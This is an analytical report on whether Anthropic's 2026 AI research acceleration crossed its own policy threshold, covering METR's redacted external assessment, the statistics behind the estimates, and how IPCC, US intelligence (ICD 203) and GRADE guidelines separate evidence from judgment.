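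That is a different comparison from the one in the threshold, which is with the earlier rate of progress. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and hiring alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast as before, progress runs at 1.7 × 1.2, or 2.04 times the earlier rate, even though AI has not doubled the speed of research. If AI does double the speed of research, but progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of its earlier rate because the remaining ideas are harder to find, the pace is only 1.6 times the earlier one. A reader would need to know what would have happened without AI to tell from Anthropic's public sentence whether either condition of the threshold is met.

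Anthropic was also less sure in private. METR read an unredacted version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what it found. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators from figures in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

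The public sentence accurately stated the central estimate, but it reads as though Anthropic had ruled the threshold out, which in private it had failed to do. The estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic had handled a similar situation better in May 2025, when it said openly that Claude Opus 4's result was too close to the cut-off to rule the threshold out.

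Commercial secrecy does not obviously explain the omission. Disclosing that AI might already have more than doubled the company's pace of progress would give competitors no technique to copy, and the public version already said that AI was making research significantly faster.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. The second is easier to check, because the threshold is at least a specific number, a factor of 2, whereas two people who agree that a risk is "low" may mean 0.1% and 5%.

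Readers could not have known about the private wording in August. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for voluntarily revealing alarming information, and called the document a "moderately positive update overall" on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The omission affected how readers would understand a threshold in the company's own policy, though it was far from the worst imaginable.

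### Eleven weeks of access

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on the same day as the review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

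This was much better access than METR had for its review of the February report, when it worked mainly from documents and summaries. The internal scores were especially useful because Anthropic now had unreleased models. One of these, "Model 2", appeared more powerful than Mythos, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release it. An outsider tracking public releases would miss such a model, even though Anthropic's researchers might already be using it to build the next one. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date most employees got access.

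METR's access still had limits. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion about that split.

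METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's expectations probably did not lead it to read a dramatic finding into ambiguous data. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He added that Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

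### An estimate near 1.9

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion was a judgment based on all the evidence METR saw, much of which it could not publish.

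The best public support for a doubling is the trend in AECI scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before in METR's main analysis (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It takes for granted which models belong in the analysis and how the index treats tasks of different difficulty. Other choices give quite different answers:

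| How the analysis is done | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across tasks | from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay's reading, with a sudden jump as well as a new slope | 1.63 |

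METR thought that most of its alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the scores cannot show which assumption is right. The width of the range of estimates across those assumptions therefore matters more than the interval around 1.9. Anyone who reports "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" is accepting METR's choice of assumptions, because the interval does not include the uncertainty about that choice.

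METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone might have understated their earlier scores and so exaggerated the later rise, which would weaken the case for a doubling. Or Anthropic might tailor its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading and leave the case for a doubling intact.

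The estimate of 1.7 comes from a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Mowshowitz says METR's figure is higher because its analysis includes more of the recent internal models. He argues that the internal models rule out a single large step when Mythos arrived with no lasting change of pace, an explanation that would still fit the data from public models alone.

dprkay was less certain that the change in slope accounted for everything. Mythos models belong to a larger family than the earlier Opus models, and a larger model can score better without anyone having done research faster. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. METR's data do count against a jump alone, as dprkay accepted. But a company could release a much larger model once, gain several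 points, and then carry on at only a moderately faster pace. A single trend line through all the points would make this look like a bigger acceleration than it was.

### How likely it was that the pace had doubled

Although the estimate of 1.9 is below 2, the interval around it does not support a firm conclusion that the first condition had not been met in October. A rough calculation shows how likely a doubling was on METR's main analysis.

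The calculation needs three assumptions. The first is that the interval can be read as a 95% chance that the true value lies between 1.5 and 2.8. The second is that the true value is equally likely to be above or below 1.9. The third is that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a natural choice for a ratio and suits an interval that extends further above 1.9 than below it.

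On a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval is ln 2.8 − ln 1.5 = 0.624 wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.159. The threshold is ln 2 − ln 1.9 = 0.051 above the estimate, or about a third of a standard deviation. About 37% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point. The interval is lopsided even on this scale, and calculating the standard deviation from its upper side alone gives about 40%. METR's main analysis therefore implies nearly a two-in-five chance that progress in October was running at more than twice the earlier rate.

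The estimated chance of a doubling depends much more on the choice of analysis than on the shape of the curve. If the analysis that includes all developers is right, and its estimate of 1.4 has the same relative uncertainty, the chance falls to about 1%. Giving three-to-one odds in favour of the main analysis over that one would put it at about 28%. Accepting METR's overall judgment of "around twice", including the evidence it could not publish, would put it at about 50%.

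As with the biological thresholds, ruling out a doubling requires a very small probability, and even 28% is too high. But the index has not shown a doubling either, since all but the last of these probabilities are below 50%.

METR calculated the July figure of 1.97 from a different indicator, so the difference between it and October's 1.9 does not mean that progress slowed. Brinsa gives no interval for the July figure, which leaves Anthropic's own description as the only guide to the probability that the true value exceeded 2. Because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, it must have put that probability at less than half. But it also called exceeding 2 "plausible", so it cannot have considered the probability negligible.

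### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR ruled out one rival explanation with confidence: training compute had not grown fast enough to account for the acceleration. A reviewer with access to company records can measure that growth.

The rest of the explanation was a judgment. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, an estimate it called substantially uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

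Whether the 80% share meets the second condition depends on how one reads it. If AI by itself must double the pace, Anthropic was some way short in October. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the earlier rate. For an 80% share to amount to a doubling, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate. If AI only has to be the main reason for a doubling, 80% is easily enough. The word "plausibly" favours the second reading, but Cotra's summary of the policy does not settle the question.

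nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, raised a more basic objection after METR published its assessment. In 2024, OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI doing research, because the AI agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024. They showed one of similar size in late 2025. nostalgebraist asked why this should not be the same one-time gain from the same kind of training, arriving later at a different company.

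Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) independently supports the first part of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. The objection also applies to the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period when, on nostalgebraist's account, the company had not yet gained the full benefit of a method its rival was already using. METR itself listed an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate might be too high. By nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic is now progressing faster than OpenAI did after it accelerated, but not twice as fast. If the "fastest sustained rate" could come from another company, Anthropic would probably be well below the threshold.

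METR would presumably answer that the cause has changed. It accepted that other factors mattered in late 2025 and argued that AI explains most of the faster pace now. But according to Cotra, its reasons for thinking so were redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how well they meet the objection. Future data should help distinguish the two explanations. If reasoning training caused a one-time change, Anthropic's trend should continue in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did. If AI is causing the acceleration, the line should get steeper as the models improve, unless something else slows the work down.

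Anthropic's employees gave a far larger number than METR. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average answer in October was that the best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR considered this very loose evidence, and an emoji poll is even less careful than the survey of sixteen employees on Opus 4.6.

Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals would be consistent with a doubling of the company's pace, as Cotra explains. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and the quality of its training methods. If compute accounted for a third to a half of past progress and is still growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a wider range of 2 to 3 times because of uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

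Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work. To make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would have to do 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls.

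The match gives Cotra's model limited support, because the model could have fitted many different poll results. If researchers' work counted for one third of the result instead of half, the same reasoning would imply 8 to 27 times as much work, and if it counted for two thirds, only about 3 to 5 times. Cotra's calculation does show that a large gain in personal productivity is compatible with a much smaller gain in the company's pace, so the polls cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

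### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. A table in the assessment describes what METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the items METR saw but could not describe publicly.

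Outsiders can check some parts of METR's conclusion more fully than others. METR published the graph, so dprkay could redraw it, and other people can test whether the trend line fairly summarizes the points. They cannot check the scores of the unreleased models. For AI's share, they have only METR's estimate and a partial account of its reasons. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

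Access to the redacted material might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Another team could reasonably attribute a different share to AI from the same evidence. But outsiders would learn whether METR's 80% rested on strong evidence or on a preference among several weak explanations.

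Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in a post quoted by Brinsa that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

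This argument is reasonable, since anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly has reason not to want a public guide to accelerating it. It is strongest for algorithms and training methods, and weaker for bare ratios and probabilities. Anthropic could publish its estimate of AI's share, with a range, and keep the methods behind it secret. The August report shows why that would help, since the sentence missing from its public version was about how uncertain the company was.

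Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none, and credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He also suggested that Congress demand the full version. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, which makes the assessment much better than one the company conducts itself. But Anthropic had the final say over what non-public information could be published, so METR had to choose between publishing without its best evidence and not publishing at all.

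### From "may imminently meet" to a determination

In the same week that METR published its two reports, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies file an S-1 with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic planned to go public later in November.

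Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's assessment and the wording of the July policy. She works at METR but had no part in the project, did not see the redacted evidence, and was giving a personal opinion. Her conclusion is reasonable if "about twice as fast" is enough for the first condition and AI only has to be the main cause for the second. Someone who required the index itself to show a doubling, or who thought METR's baseline unusually slow, could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not crossed it. This disagreement would be as much about what the policy means as about the evidence.

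The investor statement is also hard to reconcile with the policy. Anthropic meets the first condition if it observes a doubling or expects one. If it expects to reach twice the earlier rate within months, it has arguably met that condition already, even if the current rate is only 1.9 times the earlier one. The statement does say "may", and a company can think a doubling is possible without expecting it. But the policy, as Cotra summarises it, does not specify how likely a doubling has to be before Anthropic counts as expecting it, or how far ahead the company should look.

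Later in November, as Zinner reported, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. It did not have to settle whether the true figure for October was above or below 2, or wait for a trend that can only become clear after the acceleration has happened. That is a sensible basis for an early warning. But the policy had allowed Anthropic to decide this way since July, including in August, when it told the public "not yet" while privately thinking it plausible that it had already passed 2.

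## How climate, intelligence and medical reports separate evidence from judgment

People who write climate assessments, intelligence reports and medical guidelines follow written rules meant to keep evidence, uncertainty and judgment visibly separate. Researchers have tested some of these rules on readers and on the people who apply them, with mixed results.

### The IPCC's four scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, publishes assessments of what scientists know about the climate. Its authors have to condense thousands of studies into findings that governments can use. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out how authors should express their certainty about those findings, and the IPCC kept the same process for its Sixth Assessment Report. It uses four scales:

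| Scale | What the authors are rating | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence | limited, medium, robust |
| Agreement | how far it points the same way | low, medium, high |
| Confidence | whether the finding is valid | five levels, from very low to very high |
| Likelihood | the probability of an outcome | seven terms, from exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) to virtually certain (99–100%) |

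Authors first rate the evidence and the agreement. If both are weak, they report only those two ratings. If both are strong, they also give a level of confidence or a probability, and in intermediate cases they do so when they can. No formula converts the two ratings into a level of confidence, so two teams could both rate the evidence medium and the agreement high, report different levels of confidence, and both be following the guidance.

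How much authors may claim also depends on what they know about the quantity. If they know only whether it will rise or fall, they state the direction and their confidence in it. If they can defend a range, they give it, with its probability where possible. They publish a full probability distribution only when they have high confidence in it. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

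Readers cannot tell from a likelihood term alone whether it rests on a measurement. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and the authors may have based that figure on statistics, climate models or expert opinion. To find out which, readers have to check what Mastrandrea and colleagues call the "traceable account", a passage in the chapter where the authors describe their evidence and how they evaluated it. It can also cover their assumptions, their standards of evidence and how they reconciled conflicting results. The account separates evidence from judgment more clearly than any of the four scales.

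Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that new estimates often stay too close to old ones. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins.

### One climate finding and the trail behind it

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. While the IPCC was preparing its Sixth Assessment Report, an earlier version of one diagram gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with no level of confidence. A list of corrections replaced this with a very likely range between 2°C ("high confidence") and 5°C ("medium confidence"). The best estimate stayed at 3°C.

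The temperatures are identical, but the second version is much more informative. The IPCC explains that a very likely range in this assessment covers the middle 90% of the probability, so there is about a 5% chance that the true value is above 5°C. The added labels show that the IPCC had less confidence in this upper limit than in the lower one, and the upper limit matters most to anyone worried about a catastrophe. Without the labels, a reader who knew the IPCC's rules would have wrongly inferred at least high confidence in both limits, because authors may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high. The guidance also calls for high confidence before authors attach a probability to a range. The IPCC departed from that guidance here, which made the finding clearer.

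The earlier version ended with "7.5.5" in curly brackets. The IPCC puts references like this after its key findings to direct readers to the chapter sections that support them. Chapter 7 gives separate estimates of climate sensitivity from different lines of evidence, including measured temperatures and ancient climates, alongside the combined assessment. Someone who thinks the IPCC gave ancient climates too much weight can therefore accept every individual estimate and dispute only how the IPCC combined them. The IPCC also charts how the estimate has changed since the Charney Report, an American study from 1979.

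Judgment enters an AI threshold decision at seven points. The IPCC's rules identify it best at two of them, the weighing of conflicting results and the final determination. They are less helpful for the choice of tests, cut-offs and test conditions, which roughly correspond to climate scientists' choices about which studies and models to use and how far to trust each one. A good traceable account will cover these choices, but the guidance does not define where "medium" evidence ends and "robust" evidence begins. The IPCC leaves the risk rating mostly to its readers. Its authors describe possible outcomes, including improbable and very harmful ones, and governments decide how much risk to accept.

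A report can also attach a precise probability label to a vague claim. In 2007 the IPCC called it very unlikely that a major system of ocean currents would undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. The guidance defines "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10%, but readers who know this can still disagree about what counts as large and abrupt.

Critics of the system mostly object to how authors arrive at the labels. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint on climate policy research, argues that confidence levels often come from expert judgment rather than a transparent, repeatable process. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, adds that the panel generally does not assess the uncertainty created by its own judgment process. Authors also disagree about how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. Some treat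 "very likely" and "very high confidence" as two ways of expressing the same belief, while others use likelihood for a model's output and confidence for how far they trust it. A reader who doesn't know which convention a chapter follows cannot be sure what its labels mean.

### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Readers may misunderstand likelihood terms even when authors use them correctly. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community interpreted the terms. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of which the researchers had reworded so that negative terms appeared as often as positive ones. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values they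 thought consistent with it.

One of the four groups of volunteers saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a numerical range next to each term, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one within it. The table below pools the two groups that saw no numbers in the sentences, and separately pools the two that did.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
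|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical volunteer saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Volunteers consistently erred towards the middle of the scale, so they underestimated how sure the scientists were. Attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain the differences between volunteers. Some of the reworded sentences contain confusing double negatives, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

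The table of definitions barely helped. Only 6% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Printing the official range in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside it, down from 53%.

The problem extends beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a later study with 25 samples, 17 languages and nearly 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took one "very likely" sentence to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

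Budescu also wanted the IPCC to change its definitions, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than what people usually mean by these words. Budescu and colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans used the terms and checked them against the answers of Australian and British participants. About 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, while 26% matched the IPCC's. The objection is that institutions that deal with rare disasters need words for very small probabilities. If "very unlikely" covered everything up to 20%, they would need another term for 5%, and readers would probably misjudge that one too. Using numbers as well as words avoids most of this difficulty.

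The European Food Safety Authority recommends an adapted version of the IPCC's scale to its own scientists. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviewed this research and found that the literature consistently criticised the use of verbal terms alone.

### The Iraq estimate and the rule that followed

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, on Iraq's weapons programmes. One of its key judgments was that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

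The sentence about Baghdad presents an inference as if it were something the agencies had observed. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the American analysts who relied on his account could not question him. Because Iraq had hidden weapons before, the analysts also assumed it was still hiding them, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

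The estimate included a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau on the nuclear programme, and it listed confidence levels for some of its judgments, including high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. But NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, counts it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Readers couldn't tell that part of the analysts' certainty depended on one man they had never interviewed.

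The Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a reform law in 2004, which required agencies to evaluate how well their reports expressed uncertainty. The Director of National Intelligence issued a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the new version with later amendments, has nine requirements, one of which is that analysts clearly distinguish intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

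This adds a useful third category, assumptions, to measurement and judgment. Analysts have to state an assumption whenever an argument depends on it or it fills an important gap in their information. They should also explain what would follow if it were wrong. On Iraq, they would have had to write that they were assuming the defector was truthful, and that without him the case for mobile laboratories would be much weaker. They might still have reached the wrong conclusion, since many of them sincerely believed it, but a policymaker would have known to ask whether the defector was truthful.

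ODNI also requires analysts to consider alternative explanations, describe the quality of their sources, and say whether a major judgment differs from earlier ones and why. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change their judgments. Each agency must review its own reports against the standard, and an independent official, called an ombuds, can look into analysts' concerns about bias or political pressure.

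ICD 203 covers more of the seven points than the IPCC's guidance does. It requires analysts to identify the weighing of conflicting results and the determination as judgments. Choosing a stand-in for the real danger counts as an assumption, which analysts must state if their argument depends on it. The rules on sources and methods cover much of what would be test conditions in an AI evaluation. The indicators serve partly as a cut-off, because they commit analysts in advance to what would count as important new evidence. But the directive does not require analysts to attach a number to the indicators or explain why they chose one over another. It also has no rule about the wording of the original question. Analysts must discuss what their findings imply for American interests, but policymakers decide whether a risk is acceptable.

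### The intelligence agencies' probability words

The directive has its own list of seven probability terms, with ranges that do not overlap:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance |
| 55–80% | likely |
| 80–95% | very likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Intelligence analysts are also not allowed to state a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them, whereas the IPCC combined the two in its finding on climate sensitivity. Separating them can prevent misreading. An analyst can have high confidence, based on excellent sources, that an event has only a 30% chance of happening, and a hurried reader may remember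 only the word "high". But when the two are separated, anyone who quotes a single sentence leaves out either the confidence or the likelihood.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people understood the probability terms used in intelligence reports. 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability the writers could have meant. Some saw only the words. Others could click a link to the table of definitions, hover over a term to see its range, or read the range in brackets in the sentence.

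The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, their range would share 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
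| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table clicked on it, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight statements. A table of definitions at the back of a report will therefore reach only a minority of its readers. People did better with the intelligence terms than Budescu's participants did with the IPCC's. Wintle and colleagues attributed this partly to the intelligence terms' non-overlapping ranges and partly to their own more sensitive scoring. Their participants had signed up to hear about a research project, so they may have been more attentive than ordinary readers.

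Many analysts dislike giving numbers because they worry that readers will mistake a judgment for a measurement. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "1/10" to verbal forecasts from 2004 to 2011. Members of the unit resisted at first because they thought that numbers, especially percentages, would suggest a scientific calculation or measurement. Their fear was reasonable, but they got used to the figures, and the head of the unit reported that the figures made people pay more attention to the judgments and made the uncertainty more transparent. A number makes a judgment easier to understand and to check later, but readers also need to know that it is a judgment.

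### Fifteen raters and sixty-four reports

An organisation that requires its staff to separate evidence from judgment needs someone to check whether they have. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether people applying ICD 203 to the same report would reach the same verdict. They hired 15 people who had completed or were doing research degrees in the arts and humanities and had marked essays before. After two hours of training and practice, each person scored the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a version of the agencies' scoring guide.

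The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters give each report the same score and close to 0 if the scores barely help distinguish better reports from worse ones. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor. Roughly speaking, just over a third of the variation in one person's scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest from differences between raters and from chance. Averaging the scores of three raters raised the correlation to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90.

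Much of the disagreement came from one criterion, the effective use of visual information, which had little to do with these problems and which raters applied very inconsistently. Without it, the figure for three raters rose to 0.76, almost as high as for six raters using the full guide.

The raters' comments are more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the standard, because the rules make it easy to reward reports that only appear to separate evidence from judgment. One rater complained that the guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. Others said that a report could score well without answering the question, and that a writer could lose more marks for explaining a probability wrongly than for not explaining it at all. A report can have separate sections for evidence, assumptions and judgments and still omit the decisive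 assumption from all three.

The raters had no background in intelligence, and the problems were artificial. Marcoci and colleagues saw no obvious reason why professionals new to the task would do much better, but they left open how experienced assessors would perform on real reports, which are also harder to judge. The agencies' own evaluation office already uses several assessors, but the study gives reason to doubt any evaluation in which one person decides whether a document meets such a standard.

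It could not show whether reports that meet the standard are more accurate, since people can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that influential insiders shaped the agencies' rules of good practice without testing them systematically, and that some of the rules may even make analysis worse. Their criticism covers much more than the separation of evidence from judgment. But a rule does not necessarily improve decisions just because it was adopted after a famous failure.

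### GRADE's separate columns

Many panels that write medical guidelines, including the World Health Organization's, use a system called GRADE. They first rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high. The panel then lowers the rating if the trials had serious flaws, if their results conflict or are imprecise, if unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect. Evidence is indirect when the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those the panel cares about, as when a trial measures blood pressure but the question is about strokes.

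The panel then fills in an evidence-to-decision table. Each row is a question, such as how large the benefits are, how large the harms are, how much patients value the outcomes, and whether the treatment is affordable. One column holds the panel's judgment, often chosen from a list such as "trivial", "small", "moderate" and "large". Another holds the research evidence, and a third usually holds other considerations. A reader can therefore compare the panel's judgment on each question with what the studies found. Finally, the panel makes a recommendation and labels it strong or conditional.

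GRADE separated the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence even before it had these tables. A WHO panel relied on that separation in 2006, when it met to advise on treating people with H5N1 bird flu. No trials had tested antiviral drugs in these patients, so the panel used trials in ordinary flu, laboratory and animal studies, and a handful of cases. It rated the certainty of that evidence as very low but still made a strong recommendation to give the drug oseltamivir. More than half of the people with confirmed infections had died, and the panel explained that it placed a high value on preventing deaths and a low value on avoiding side effects and cost.

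A reader could accept either the evidence rating or the recommendation and reject the other. The panel's reasoning resembles the case for a precautionary designation in AI, but the panel used a published scale to state how weak its evidence was and said which values had outweighed that weakness.

Separate labels also let outsiders check how an organisation behaves over time. Alexander and colleagues (2014) examined the 43 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE, and found that 160 of their 289 strong recommendations (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these were probably justified, as the one for bird flu was. But GRADE's developers advise panels to combine strong recommendations with weak evidence only in unusual circumstances, and it's hard to believe that circumstances were unusual in more than half of the cases. Nobody could have discovered this by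 counting if the WHO had given each recommendation a single overall grade.

GRADE marks one of the seven points, the choice of test, better than the IPCC or ICD 203 does, because it treats indirectness as a formal reason for lowering a rating. Its rating of flaws in the trials covers many of the conditions under which researchers ran them. The table marks the weighing of results and the determination, and it shows the values that go into the final recommendation, which correspond to the risk rating. GRADE is weakest on cut-offs. Panels often choose between a "moderate" and a "large" benefit without saying where one ends and the other begins, so the table shows that they judged the size but not what standard they used, which is the same gap as in "significant" uplift.

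### How well GRADE raters agree

Studies of GRADE suggest that a structured procedure can make judgments more consistent. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked ten students of research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the GRADE criteria. The agreement score rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the GRADE members.

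The experts' unaided impressions were no more consistent than the students', which suggests that the improvement came from the procedure rather than experience. The study could not separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of looking at the evidence a second time, and some participants belonged to the group that invented the system, so they were not typical users. It also measured how well participants agreed without checking whether their judgments were correct.

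Reviewers agree less when the evidence is messy. Berkman and colleagues (2013) tested a closely related system that an American health agency uses for its reviews. Experienced reviewers often disagreed widely about the strength of the same evidence, especially when they could not combine the results statistically or had to weigh randomised trials against other kinds of study. An AI company's mix of quizzes, small trials and expert impressions is usually closer to this messy evidence.

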